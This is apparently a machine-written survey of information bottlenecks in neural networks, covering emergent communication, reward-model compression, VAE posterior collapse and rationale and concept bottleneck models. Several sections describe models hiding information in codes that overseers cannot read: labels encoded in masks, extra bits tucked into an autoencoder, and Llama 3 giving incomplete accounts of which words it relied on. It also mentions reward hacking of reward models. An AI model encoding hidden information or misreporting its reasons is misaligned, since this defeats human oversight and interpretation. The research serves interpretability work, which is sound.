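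*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) studied a game played by two neural networks with photographs of 463 kinds of thing. The sender saw two images and sent one symbol, and the receiver had to pick the target from the same two images in random order. After successful training, the similarities between images in one network's representations had a correlation of 0.98 with those in the other's, but only 0.33 with those in the original image features. The sender represented two pictures of avocados as very different, and a cabin in a field as nearly identical to a telephone.

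Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the images with random noise. The pair still picked the right target 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In another version of the game, meant to encourage concepts, the receiver saw different pictures of the same two kinds of thing. Pairs trained on that version scored 87% on noise and 83% on the photographs. The symbols evidently expressed some low-level comparison between the two inputs. The main results used 100 symbols, but Bouchacourt and Baroni saw the same patterns with vocabularies of 2 to 1,000, so even a one-bit channel did not lead to recognisable concepts. Both networks received features from a fixed image network. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that such studies therefore cannot show how communication would shape a network's own vision.

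Networks may not compress unless training encourages it. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, had a speaker identify one of 1,000 inputs to a listener in messages of up to 30 symbols. Like words, the inputs had very unequal frequencies, and the most common made up 13% of the total. In human languages common words tend to be short, but these networks gave the most common inputs the longest messages. With 40 symbols to choose from, a message could carry about 150 bits, whereas identifying an input takes only about 7.5 bits on average. Longer messages were easier for the listener to tell apart, and training did not penalise the speaker for length. When Chaabouni and colleagues added such a penalty, common inputs got shorter messages, though a short message can be just as arbitrary as a long one.

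### What compression removed from reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers as a person might, and developers train the language model to get high scores. If the reward model relies on irrelevant features, such as an answer's length, the language model can learn to exploit them. In 2024 Miao, Zhang and colleagues proposed InfoRM, a reward model with a variational information bottleneck meant to filter out such features.

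Liu and Shukla (2026), in *Compression at a Cost*, examined which features a bottleneck of this kind removes. They trained reward models on safety data at several values of β, then fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations just before and just after the bottleneck. The spurious features disappeared completely, but features relevant to safety also became weaker. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, an ordinary model had a higher average score than the best compressed one. Liu and Shukla conclude that compression produces specialised safety auditors that are worse at judging preferences in general.

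This fits the objective, because a feature survives if it improves the predictions by more than β times the bits it uses, whether or not people consider it important. The spurious features may not have disappeared completely, since a sparse autoencoder can miss information that the activations still contain.

### What supervision has to supply

Compression can make a network discard details that contribute little to its objective. It can also favour separate dimensions for factors that need different precision. When several codes meet the objective equally well, choosing the readable one requires information beyond the objective. An auxiliary variable can rule out codes that mix the factors, if the factors satisfy the independence assumption. Naming the factors requires labelled examples, as in concept bottleneck models. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* applies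 such labels to reward models.

Training a representation to match labels does not stop it from carrying other information. In an Alignment Forum post, Cunningham describes a toy autoencoder that had to store a string of binary digits in half as many numbers. Training pulled each number towards one digit from the first half of the string. The encoder learned to do this, but it also encoded the second half in small variations around those values. Cunningham then trained eight such autoencoders, froze their decoders, and trained new encoders with a randomly chosen decoder for each batch of data. The eight autoencoders had encoded the extra digits in different ways, so the new encoders mostly failed to transmit those digits but still transmitted the labelled ones. The method would not remove a hidden encoding that all the autoencoders shared, and Cunningham warns that they might converge on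 one in some situations.

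## When does a strong decoder ignore its latent variable?

The encoders in the last section sent codes that people often could not read. The encoder of a variational autoencoder can also learn to send a code that carries no information about the input. This failure is called posterior collapse, and it is most common when the decoder is a language model.

*The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes film reviews. An ordinary language model picks one token at a time and never explicitly decides whether the review will be positive. A model with a latent variable, one that is not in the training data, could use it to make that decision before writing the first word. A person who knew what the variable meant could then read the decision from its value. But if the decoder can already write good reviews without the variable, training does little to make it use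 the variable.

### The two costs of a variational autoencoder

A standard variational autoencoder has the β-VAE's objective with β = 1. Written as a loss for a text x, with q(z|x) for the encoder's distribution over codes, it is

L(x) = E[−ln p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ r(z)).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the code length. With natural logarithms, both are measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) calls the averages of these two terms the distortion D and the rate R.

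With β = 1, L(x) is an upper bound on −ln p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model generates x from a code drawn at random from the prior. By Bayes' rule, r(z) p(x|z) = p(x) p(z|x). Here p(z|x) is the true posterior, the distribution over the codes from which this decoder could have generated x. Substituting gives

L(x) = −ln p(x) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)).

The last term is the encoder's error in approximating the true posterior. It is rarely zero when the code carries information, because encoders usually produce simple Gaussian distributions and the true posterior seldom has that shape.

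*Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (Chen, Kingma and colleagues, 2016) interprets the loss L as the length of a message. A sender draws a code z from q(z|x), transmits it, and then transmits whatever the receiver still needs to recover x. The sender can use the bits of a second message to make the random draw, and a receiver who knows q can recover those bits. When they are subtracted, the average length is exactly L. The posterior error is the extra length from using q instead of the true posterior.

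### Why the code does not pay for itself

An autoregressive decoder predicts each token from the code and all the earlier tokens:

p(x|z) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, z).

During training, the decoder predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the text it has to reconstruct. A sufficiently powerful decoder can represent any distribution over texts this way without using the latent variable z. Its lowest possible average loss is then the entropy of the text, H(X), and the code adds nothing to the loss because the encoder outputs only noise.

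Suppose the encoder now sends something useful. The uncertainty that remains about the text is H(X|Z) = H(X) − I(X;Z), so the code can reduce the reconstruction loss from H(X) by at most I(X;Z). The rate is at least I(X;Z), by the bound used in the variational information bottleneck, so using the code cannot bring the total loss below H(X).

A simplified version of an example in Fleuret shows how a latent code can take as many nats as it saves on the tokens. Each text has 100 tokens, which are all "good" or all "bad" with equal probability. Without a code, the first token takes ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats to encode and the other 99 take none, because the decoder can copy the first. With a code that specifies the word, the tokens take none, but the code itself takes 0.69 nats. In Fleuret's version, each token has a small chance of being flipped. Without a code, the decoder then needs several tokens to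 be confident of the hidden value, but the totals with and without a code are still equal.

Posterior error breaks the tie in favor of ignoring the code. If texts have an entropy of 40 nats and a code conveys 5 of those nats with a posterior error of 0.5, the best reconstruction loss is 35 nats, the code adds 5, and the error adds 0.5, for a total of 40.5. If the decoder ignores the code, the true posterior is the same as the prior, and the encoder can match it exactly by sending pure noise, so the total is 40. Chen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently strong decoder should ignore the code even if training finds the best possible solution.

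Better methods can shrink the posterior error. *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding* (Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) describes a compression method that asymptotically removes the extra message length this error causes. In the example, this would reduce the message length with the code to 40, which only equals the length without it.

Real decoders are not perfect, so using the code can lower the total loss. If a weaker decoder has a loss of 43 nats without the code, and using the code adds 5.5 nats but reduces the reconstruction loss to 36, the total falls by 1.5 nats to 41.5. A code is worth using when it supplies something the decoder predicts badly from the earlier tokens.

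### What happened with sentences

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) tried to capture the style, topic and broad syntax of a sentence in one vector with a variational autoencoder. The encoder and decoder were both recurrent networks, then the standard design for language models. With straightforward training, nearly every run ended with a rate of zero.

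Bowman and colleagues attributed this to the training process. Early in training, the code is mostly noise and the preceding words are easy to use, so the decoder learns to rely on the words. Once it ignores the code, the encoder receives hardly any gradient to make the code more useful, and the decoder continues to ignore it. Chen and colleagues added the argument about incentives a year later.

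Bowman and colleagues also tested a decoder that was not given the earlier words. They compared models with and without a code on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and kept only settings in which the encoder sent a non-trivial amount of information. The losses below are in nats, averaged per sentence on test data.

| Decoder | Loss without a code | Loss with a code | Rate included in that loss |
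|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the earlier words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| Does not see them | 135 | 125 | 15 |

With the ordinary decoder, the code added 2 nats to the total loss and reduced the reconstruction loss by 1. With the decoder that did not receive the earlier words, it added 15 nats and reduced the reconstruction loss by 25. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models with a code, because their losses are upper bounds and the other models' losses are exact. Still, the code was far more useful when the decoder could not get the same information from the preceding words.

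### The same loss at different rates

If using the code breaks even, the loss cannot show whether a model uses it. Alemi and colleagues prove that

H(X) − D ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R.

With unlimited model capacity, every point on the line D + R = H(X) is achievable, and all have the same loss. These points range from zero rate, where the decoder generates everything without using the code, to zero distortion, where the code contains the whole input.

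They found nearly equal losses in practice too, when they trained a model with a powerful autoregressive decoder on images of handwritten digits at several values of β. One run had a rate of 0.0004 nats and a distortion of 80.6, while another had a rate of 6.2 and a distortion of 74.1, so the totals were 80.6 and 80.3. The first model generated convincing digits, but when its encoder received an 8, its decoder drew a 3. The second preserved the digit and the width of the strokes while varying other details. At β = 0.1 the rate rose to 156 nats and the reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the total loss was 161 and images generated from random codes looked poor.

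Alemi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting rate and distortion separately. A low total loss shows that the model fits the data, but anyone who wants to read the latent code also needs to know whether it carries information.

### Collapse from poor training

Collapse can also occur when a model that uses the code would have a lower loss. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) traced such a case to an encoder that learns too slowly, in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*. The posterior error can shrink either because the encoder learns to match the decoder's true posterior or because the decoder changes until its true posterior matches the encoder's current output. At the start of training, the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution for every text, so the decoder can reduce the error by ignoring the code.

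He et al. trained a model with a one-dimensional code on artificial sequences. The decoder began to use the code for some sequences, but the encoder's outputs barely changed, and the decoder gradually stopped depending on the code. To prevent this, they train the encoder almost to convergence before each decoder update. They return to ordinary training once the mutual information between the input and the code stops rising, usually within five passes through the data.

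They tested the method on text from Yahoo. The second column below is their estimate of −ln p(x), averaged over test texts and five runs. All figures are in nats.

| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Rate | Estimated I(X;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a code | 328.0 | – | – |
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 329.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With KL annealing | 328.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With β = 0.2 | 332.2 | 19.1 | 3.3 |
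| With extra encoder training | 328.2 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| With extra encoder training and annealing | 326.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 |

The last model did better than the language model without a code, so collapse was not the best solution available to this decoder. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' argument, which assumes a decoder that can model the text fully by itself. But the improvement was only 1.3 nats out of 328, and a stronger decoder would gain less from the code. The extra encoder training made the run 2.2 times as long as ordinary training.

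A high rate is poor evidence of a useful code. The model with β = 0.2 had a rate of 19.1 nats, but its code carried only about 3.3 nats of information about the input. The other 15.8 nats measure how far the overall distribution of codes had moved from the prior. A more direct test of whether the decoder uses the code is to replace the code and check whether the output changes.

### Collapse in linear models

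Even a weak decoder can ignore part of its code. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) analyses models whose encoder and decoder are each a single linear layer. These decoders see no earlier tokens and have very limited capacity, yet collapse can still be the best possible solution.

In the simplest case, the encoder's noise has the same variance as the prior. The code then drops any direction in the data whose variance is no greater than βη², where η² is the variance of the decoder's output noise. Suppose the data varies along two directions, with variances of 4 and 0.5, and η² is 1. At β = 1, the code keeps the first direction and drops the second. At β = 5, it drops both, which is complete collapse.

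Wang and Ziyin attribute collapse to the part of the KL term that pulls the code's means towards zero. To transmit a direction, the encoder has to move the means away from zero, and a faint direction does not improve reconstruction enough to offset the penalty. They show that collapse can occur whether or not training can adjust η², although earlier work had suggested that making η² adjustable would eliminate it. Assuming less output noise or lowering β prevents collapse.

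### What the remedies give up

KL annealing gradually raises the weight on the KL penalty from 0 to 1 during training. This gives the encoder time to develop a useful code, but the original incentive to ignore the code returns by the end. The method can help. *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) reports that, without annealing, different random codes produced almost the same sentences. But the annealed model in He and colleagues' test still collapsed completely on both the Yahoo text and Yelp reviews.

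Keeping β below 1 throughout training weakens the penalty on information in the code. The encoder may then use codes that are unlikely under the prior, so the decoder gets little training on the codes it will receive when it generates text. In the Yahoo test, β = 0.2 gave the worst fit of all the models.

Free bits, which Kingma and colleagues proposed in 2016, removes the KL penalty up to a threshold κ by replacing the KL term in the training loss with max(0, KL − κ). If κ is 5 nats in the earlier example, the training loss is about 35 for the model that uses its code and 40 for the one that does not. The first model's loss with the full KL term is still 40.5, so free bits gives up some fit to the data in exchange for a code that carries information. The penalty also starts abruptly at the threshold, and Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019) report in *Preventing posterior collapse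 with δ-VAEs* that this made optimisation difficult in their experiments.

The δ-VAE of Razavi and colleagues keeps the standard objective but restricts the encoder and prior so that the rate cannot fall below a chosen δ. A simple version gives the two distributions different fixed variances. If the prior has variance 1 and the encoder has variance 0.25, the rate is at least (0.25 − 1 − ln 0.25)/2 ≈ 0.32 nats per dimension. For sequences, they use a prior in which successive codes are correlated and an encoder that cannot reproduce the correlation. Their best-performing encoders receive only the part of the input that the decoder has not yet generated, since a code about the past would repeat information the decoder already has.

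On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the δ-VAE matched the same decoder without a code at 2.83 bits per colour value, while its rate was roughly 30 bits per image. The two also tied on small ImageNet pictures, so adding the code neither improved nor worsened the overall fit. However, the method creates a mismatch between the prior and the codes that the encoder sends, so Razavi and colleagues trained a second prior to generate codes like those the decoder was trained on.

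Weakening the decoder makes the code more useful to it. Bowman and colleagues used word dropout, which replaces some of the earlier words with an "unknown" symbol during training. When they replaced all of the earlier words, the loss was 125 nats (second row of their table), much worse than the ordinary language model's 100. Chen and colleagues instead limited an image decoder to a small window of neighbouring pixels. This decoder can model texture from the neighbours, but it needs the code for an object's overall shape.

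### A minimum rate does not choose the content

Suppose the encoder must choose one of two codewords for every text, and the prior gives each a probability of one half. The rate is then ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats whatever the encoder does. If it always sends the same codeword, the decoder learns nothing and the total loss for our texts is 40.69. If the codeword indicates which of two equally likely groups the text belongs to, a perfect decoder reduces the reconstruction loss by 0.69 nats, which brings the total back to 40. Because the rate is fixed, ignoring the code now gives a higher loss than using it.

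A minimum rate encourages use of the code, but it does not favour a code that people would find informative. The fact in the code could be whether the review is positive or, if half of all reviews have an even number of commas, whether this one does. Both reduce the uncertainty about the text by the same amount, so the loss is 40 either way. With an imperfect decoder, the code tends to carry whatever most improves that decoder's predictions, which might be a detail of punctuation that it predicts poorly.

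Sometimes the encoder finds the right variable anyway. Alemi and colleagues generated data from a hidden yes-or-no variable plus noise, with each data point carrying 0.5 nats of information about the variable. Under the standard objective, the model fitted the data perfectly with a rate of 0.0002 nats. When they penalised any departure from a target rate of 0.5, the same model reached a rate of 0.4999 and its code separated the two hidden groups almost perfectly. Dozens of starting points gave nearly the same result. But if the model were unlimitedly flexible, any other code that conveyed 0.5 nats about the data would have had the same loss.

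Some designs give people more control over what the code contains. Chen and colleagues limit the decoder's window, which leaves long-range structure to the code. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) requires the code to reconstruct an auxiliary target, such as a low-resolution copy of the image. The model then incurs the KL penalty for the code whether or not the autoregressive decoder uses it, so using it can only help, since H(X|Z) is never greater than H(X). Designers can choose a target that captures the content they want.

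### A latent variable in a modern language model

Fleuret applied these methods to a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The Free Transformer receives a code for each token at its middle layer, and each code has one of 65,536 values. During training, an encoder computes the codes from the whole text. When the model generates text, it draws them uniformly at random. The encoder reuses the first half of the decoder's layers, so it adds only about 3% to the computation. Training applies free bits to each token separately.

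Fleuret used an artificial task to show what the code carried at different allowances. Each sequence was a row of 64 underscores with a block of eight identical letters at a random position and exclamation marks scattered at random throughout. A prompt named the letter. Fleuret generated several sequences with the same random code and looked at what they had in common.

| Free allowance per token | Total over 64 characters | What the code determined |
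|---|---|---|
| 1/64 bit | 1 bit | Almost nothing |
| 1/8 bit | 8 bits | The position of the block |
| 1 bit | 64 bits | The position and the exclamation marks |
| 8 bits | 512 bits | The whole sequence |

These results are consistent with the amount of information in the block's position and the exclamation marks. The block can start in 57 places, which takes 5.8 bits to specify, and the exclamation marks have an entropy of about 22 bits. At 1 bit per token, the encoder had enough capacity for both, so it transmitted the random marks as well as the position. At 8 bits per token, the decoder relied on the encoder for everything and produced broken sequences when it received random codes.

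The same failure occurred in language models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters when the code was allowed 4 bits per token. The larger model without a code needed about 2.6 bits per token to specify the text, so the encoder could pass the text itself to the decoder within 4 bits. Reconstruction loss and benchmark performance then both collapsed.

Training remained stable at allowances from a quarter of a bit to 2 bits. Fleuret trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with an allowance of half a bit. It scored 29.9% on HumanEval+, a programming test, compared with 26.8% for an ordinary model of the same design, and 62.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 59.2%. Results on several other tests were flat or slightly worse. Fleuret used training settings tuned for the ordinary model, so better settings might increase the gains.

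The decoder may have used much less information than the allowance permitted. Fleuret reports that reconstruction loss differed by only about 0.01 nats per token across the stable settings, while the allowance varied by about 1.2 nats. The benchmark gains suggest that even a small contribution from the code, or the different way of training, can improve a model, but they don't show what any of the code's 65,536 values means.

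## Can a model be made to show which inputs it used?

The latent codes in the last section were arbitrary numbers or symbols, so a person would still have to work out what they meant. Another kind of bottleneck lets through a small part of the input unchanged and blocks the rest, so the code consists of words or pixels that people can read. If a model receives only the words "pretty gross" from a beer review and rates the beer's appearance as bad, the reason for the rating looks obvious.

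### A selector and a predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced a widely copied design of this kind. One network, the selector, reads the whole text and produces a mask with a 1 for each word to keep and a 0 for each word to block. A second network, the predictor, receives only the kept words, called the rationale, and predicts the label. The selector is the encoder here, and the mask and kept words together are the code.

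Nobody tells the selector which words to keep. For a text x with mask z and true rating y, training minimises the average of

‖f(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|,

where f(z, x) is the predictor's output from the kept words. The λ₁ term penalises each kept word. The λ₂ term penalises each switch between keeping and blocking, which favours phrases over scattered words.

Lei and his co-authors trained the pair on beer reviews that averaged 145 words and came with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. When the selector kept 14% of the words to predict the appearance rating, 96.3% of the kept words came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance. The figure was 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. The selector had evidently found the right topic, but a word from the right sentence may not indicate whether the reviewer liked the beer.

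*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls the design's guarantee "certification of exclusion", meaning that blocked words contribute nothing to the prediction. This is true of the predictor's computation, but the selector reads every word, so a blocked word can still affect the output by changing which words the selector keeps.

### A label hidden in the mask

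The choice of words can therefore carry information by itself. Keeping one word out of 145 can convey log₂ 145 ≈ 7.2 bits, whatever the word is, while a positive or negative label needs only one bit. Keeping 20 words can convey about 80 bits, or about 7 if they must form one unbroken phrase, since the phrase can start in 126 places.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes how a pair of networks could exploit this. A selector that has learned to classify reviews by itself could keep only the first word of a negative review and only the last word of a positive one. The predictor could then classify the review from the word's position, and would be right whenever the selector was. The rationale would be as short as possible and sufficient for the prediction, but a reader would see only a word such as "the". Hiding the positions from the predictor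 would not solve the problem, because the selector could keep a full stop from positive reviews and a comma from negative ones.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) let an existing method called L2X keep only one of the 784 pixels in each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. The pixel's location can convey enough information to do this, though its brightness alone cannot, because a choice among 784 locations can convey up to 9.6 bits and naming one of ten digits takes 3.3.

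Jethani and colleagues also prove that joint training favours such solutions. They assume that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many input features as classes, and that training penalises keeping each additional feature. The best solution then keeps at most one feature of each input, and it can keep none for one of the classes, because an empty selection can stand for that class.

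Cases from real reviews are less clear-cut. In one test by Yu and colleagues on beer appearance, a model given the full text was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the design of Lei and his co-authors. That design tended to keep colour words such as "yellow". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the selector could have used some colours to mark positive reviews and others to mark negative ones. But drinkers may prefer some colours, in which case the words would be real evidence.

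Yu and colleagues got stronger evidence from a selector that first predicts the label and then uses it to choose the words. With about eight words per review, its predictor reached 87.0% accuracy, almost the same as the 87.1% of a model given the full text. But another predictor trained only on the blocked words reached 85.8%, so those words still contained nearly all the information needed to predict the label.

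### Checking the blocked words

To address this, Yu and colleagues add this other predictor to the training. It tries to predict the label from the blocked words, and training rewards the selector when this predictor fails. A selector that keeps only the first or last word now does badly, because the blocked words still contain all the evidence. With this change, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 73.6% on the blocked words, but only from 87.0% to 85.3% on the kept words. The blocked words still predicted the label far better than chance, partly because a review often makes the same point several times.

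Liu and colleagues argue that arbitrary patterns can enter even before the selector is trained to help the predictor. They trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while a second predictor, trained on full reviews, reached only about 58% on the same selections. They conclude that the first predictor had learned patterns unrelated to the reviewers' opinions. The gap probably overstates this, since the second predictor was not trained on fragments. The first predictor also did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised fragments of the training set. But memorised patterns can still start a private code. If the predictor happens to treat a full stop as a positive sign, training rewards the selector for keeping full stops in positive reviews, which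 strengthens the association.

Their remedy is an attacker, another network that selects words from each review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor relies on full stops, the attacker can select one from a negative review. Training then teaches the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative by giving every label equal probability.

### Training the predictor on random selections

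Jethani and colleagues remove the opportunity to agree on a code. In their method, REAL-X, the predictor never trains on the selector's choices. A coin toss decides whether to keep each feature, and the predictor learns to predict the label from whatever remains. Because the tosses are independent of the input and the label,

p(y | mask = S, x_S = a) = p(y | x_S = a),

where S is the set of kept features and a is their values. The mask adds nothing to the values, so the predictor has no reason to associate particular masks with particular labels. In joint training, by contrast, the predictor learns the probability of y given both the values and the fact that the selector chose S.

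If a corner pixel is black in every image of a digit, a predictor trained on random selections of pixels gives all ten digits about the same probability when it receives only that pixel. Keeping the pixel therefore doesn't help the selector, and training pushes the selector towards pixels whose brightness helps distinguish the digits. REAL-X can also train the predictor fully before training the selector, with similar results.

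A model trained on random selections, such as Jethani and colleagues' EVAL-X, can also test other methods. The table shows how accurately each method's own predictor classifies the digits, then how accurately EVAL-X classifies them from the same selected pixels. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains the selector and predictor jointly.

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
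|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Predictions from the pixel L2X selected were hardly better than guessing. This comparison favours REAL-X because its predictor is trained in the same way as EVAL-X, so an evaluation by outside experts matters more. Two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had the best average rank, at 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

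### When the deciding input stays hidden

Random selections ensure that the kept values are evidence for the label in general. They do not ensure that those values were the selector's reason in a particular case. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers this failure as well as the hidden label. Let E be 1 if the selector chose the set S and 0 otherwise. The selection is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur,

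y is not independent of E, given x_S = a.

In other words, someone who already knows the values could predict the label better by also learning that the selector had chosen them.

One of their examples has three inputs, a, b and c, each a fair coin toss. When c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. When c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. A selector that may keep only one input could keep a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. A person might then see that a was 1 and the label was 1, but would not learn that c determined whether a mattered.

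A predictor trained on random selections doesn't prevent this. If it receives only a, it gives the label a = 1 a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The selector keeps a only when it is 90% reliable, so the average log-probability of the true label is

0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44.

Always keeping a would give −0.61, and always keeping c would give −0.69, so training favors the selector that hides c. A selector can do better without hiding c only if it may keep two inputs, in which case showing c with a or b gives −0.33. Checking the blocked inputs doesn't help either, because once the selector has removed the input that matters, the rest carry no information about the label. Puli and colleagues prove that two existing tests of this sort give the encoding selector a perfect score.

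The same thing happened in practice. Puli and colleagues let REAL-X keep only one patch of each image. Each image contained two animal pictures and a coloured patch that determined which animal set the label. For every image, REAL-X kept the relevant animal and left out the colour. In an earlier test by Jethani and colleagues, on artificial data in which one input decided which others mattered, REAL-X had kept that input every time, while the jointly trained methods kept it between 24% and 62% of the time.

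A selector can also keep a word that is good evidence in most reviews but not in the one at hand. For example, a review might call the writer's day "terrible" and the film "not great". A selector that has classified the review as negative might keep "terrible", which is the stronger sign of a bad review even though here it describes the day. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues deliberately built selections that encoded a prediction through words associated with each label. On film reviews, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy with ten tokens, which was too high to flag the selections as encoding.

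Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is the average mutual information between E and the label given the kept values, multiplied by a constant that they set to 20. It is zero exactly when the selection is not encoding. In the test with animal pictures, always keeping the same patch scored −0.61, and the three encoding selectors scored between −0.87 and −5.95. Guessing without any input would score −0.69, so a lower score is a warning. The penalty has to be estimated with learned models, and the constant magnifies their errors, so a selection that is not encoding can still score badly.

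They applied the score to Llama 3, a language model. They asked it to judge the sentiment of short film reviews and list every word it had relied on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. Given "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", Llama 3 listed "hollow", and when the instruction was added, it listed "resplendent". In more than 70% of cases, it listed the right adjective but not the sentence that determined which adjective was right. The score was −2.78. No bottleneck restricted Llama 3 to the words it listed, so the list lacked even the guarantee of the select-then-predict design.

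### Measuring the bits from each input

The selector can hide a label in the mask because it reads the whole input before it decides what to keep. The Distributed Information Bottleneck takes away that overview. Estella Aguerri and Zaidi proposed it in 2018 for combining information from several sources, and Murphy and Bassett use it to find out which parts of an input matter. Each component Xᵢ of the input gets its own noisy code Uᵢ, and the decoder receives all the codes. Training minimises

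β Σ I(Xᵢ;Uᵢ) − I(U;Y),

where U is the full set of codes and a larger β means a tighter bottleneck. In practice, the variational penalty from the second section replaces each I(Xᵢ;Uᵢ), which gives an upper bound on the bits taken from each component.

Uᵢ depends only on Xᵢ and noise, so it carries no information about the rest of the input beyond what Xᵢ itself reveals. The code for a corner pixel that is always black carries zero bits about the digit. The method also doesn't choose a mask for each image, because the decoder always receives a code from every component. The noise in each code is independent, so the total information the codes carry about the input is at most the sum of what each carries separately. In each of their larger tests, Murphy and Bassett used one shared network for all the components, with a label to identify the component. The argument still holds because the network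 processed each component alone.

Separate encoding also exposes the hidden input, c, in the example with three coin tosses. The encoder for a doesn't receive c, so it cannot transmit a only when c is 1. For the decoder to determine whether a or b matters, c has to pass through its own bottleneck, so the measurement will include c's bits.

Murphy and Bassett show the difference with a network that predicts the colour at each position in the *Mona Lisa*. When a single bottleneck covered both coordinates, the network could compute the colour and then compress it, so tightening the bottleneck only degraded the colours. With separate bottlenecks for horizontal and vertical position, the network discarded the horizontal information first, which showed that vertical position explained more of the colour.

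They also applied the method to a physics problem. When a glass is slowly deformed, small groups of particles suddenly rearrange, and physicists want to know which structural features predict where this will happen. The data came from simulations of a two-dimensional glass with particles of two sizes. For each particle, the network received 100 numbers, the density of neighbours of each size at 50 distances, and predicted whether a rearrangement was about to start there.

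As the bottlenecks tightened, the network discarded most of the 100 measurements while losing only a few percentage points of accuracy. A handful of measurements gave more than 80% accuracy. These mainly described distances at which neighbours are relatively rare, whereas earlier work had found the most informative measurements at distances where neighbours are common. In gradually cooled glass, a single measurement gave nearly 85% accuracy. No single measurement worked as well in rapidly cooled glass, where accuracy fell quickly as information was removed.

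Murphy and Bassett could check the method's choices against every possible subset of the logic circuit's ten inputs, and each subset it used was the most informative of its size. Nobody has a similar way to check its choices for the glass. Densities at neighbouring distances may carry much of the same information, so a discarded measurement could still be a good predictor.

The method lacks some of the advantages of rationales. An encoder that processes each word separately cannot keep "head" only in the reviews where the beer's foam matters. The codes are learned numbers, not readable words, and Murphy and Bassett acknowledge that how the decoder combines them remains hard to interpret. The bit counts limit how much each input can contribute to the output, but they do not show which distinctions within an input the decoder uses.

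## Do concept bottleneck models decide by their concepts?

In a concept bottleneck model, such as the knee X-ray model from the first section, people choose and name the items in the code before training starts, unlike in Murphy and Bassett's method. But an item's score may also give the decoder information about things other than the concept it is named after.

### Birds, knees and three kinds of training

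Koh and colleagues also tested the design on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. The code for this task consists of 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as the colour of the wings and the shape of the beak. The original attribute labels were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings.

They trained models in three ways. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts from the image, and the decoder learns to predict the label from the true concepts. The decoder receives the encoder's scores only once both are finished. Sequential training uses the same encoder but trains the decoder on the encoder's scores. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

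label loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ sets how much the accuracy of the concepts counts. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network.

| Training | X-ray grade error | X-ray finding error | Species error | Bird attribute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
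| Ordinary network | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

The X-ray errors are root mean square errors on a grade that runs from 0 to 3. The bottleneck did not make the X-ray grades less accurate. It did raise the error on the birds, but joint training removed most of the increase.

To simulate a radiologist who corrects the model, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted scores with the true values. Correcting just two findings reduced the X-ray error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, the decoders in the sequential and joint models receive logits, unbounded numbers that a sigmoid function would turn into probabilities. No finite logit corresponds to "certainly present", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of a concept's logits in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Corrections improved accuracy in this task too, and they worked best in the independent models.

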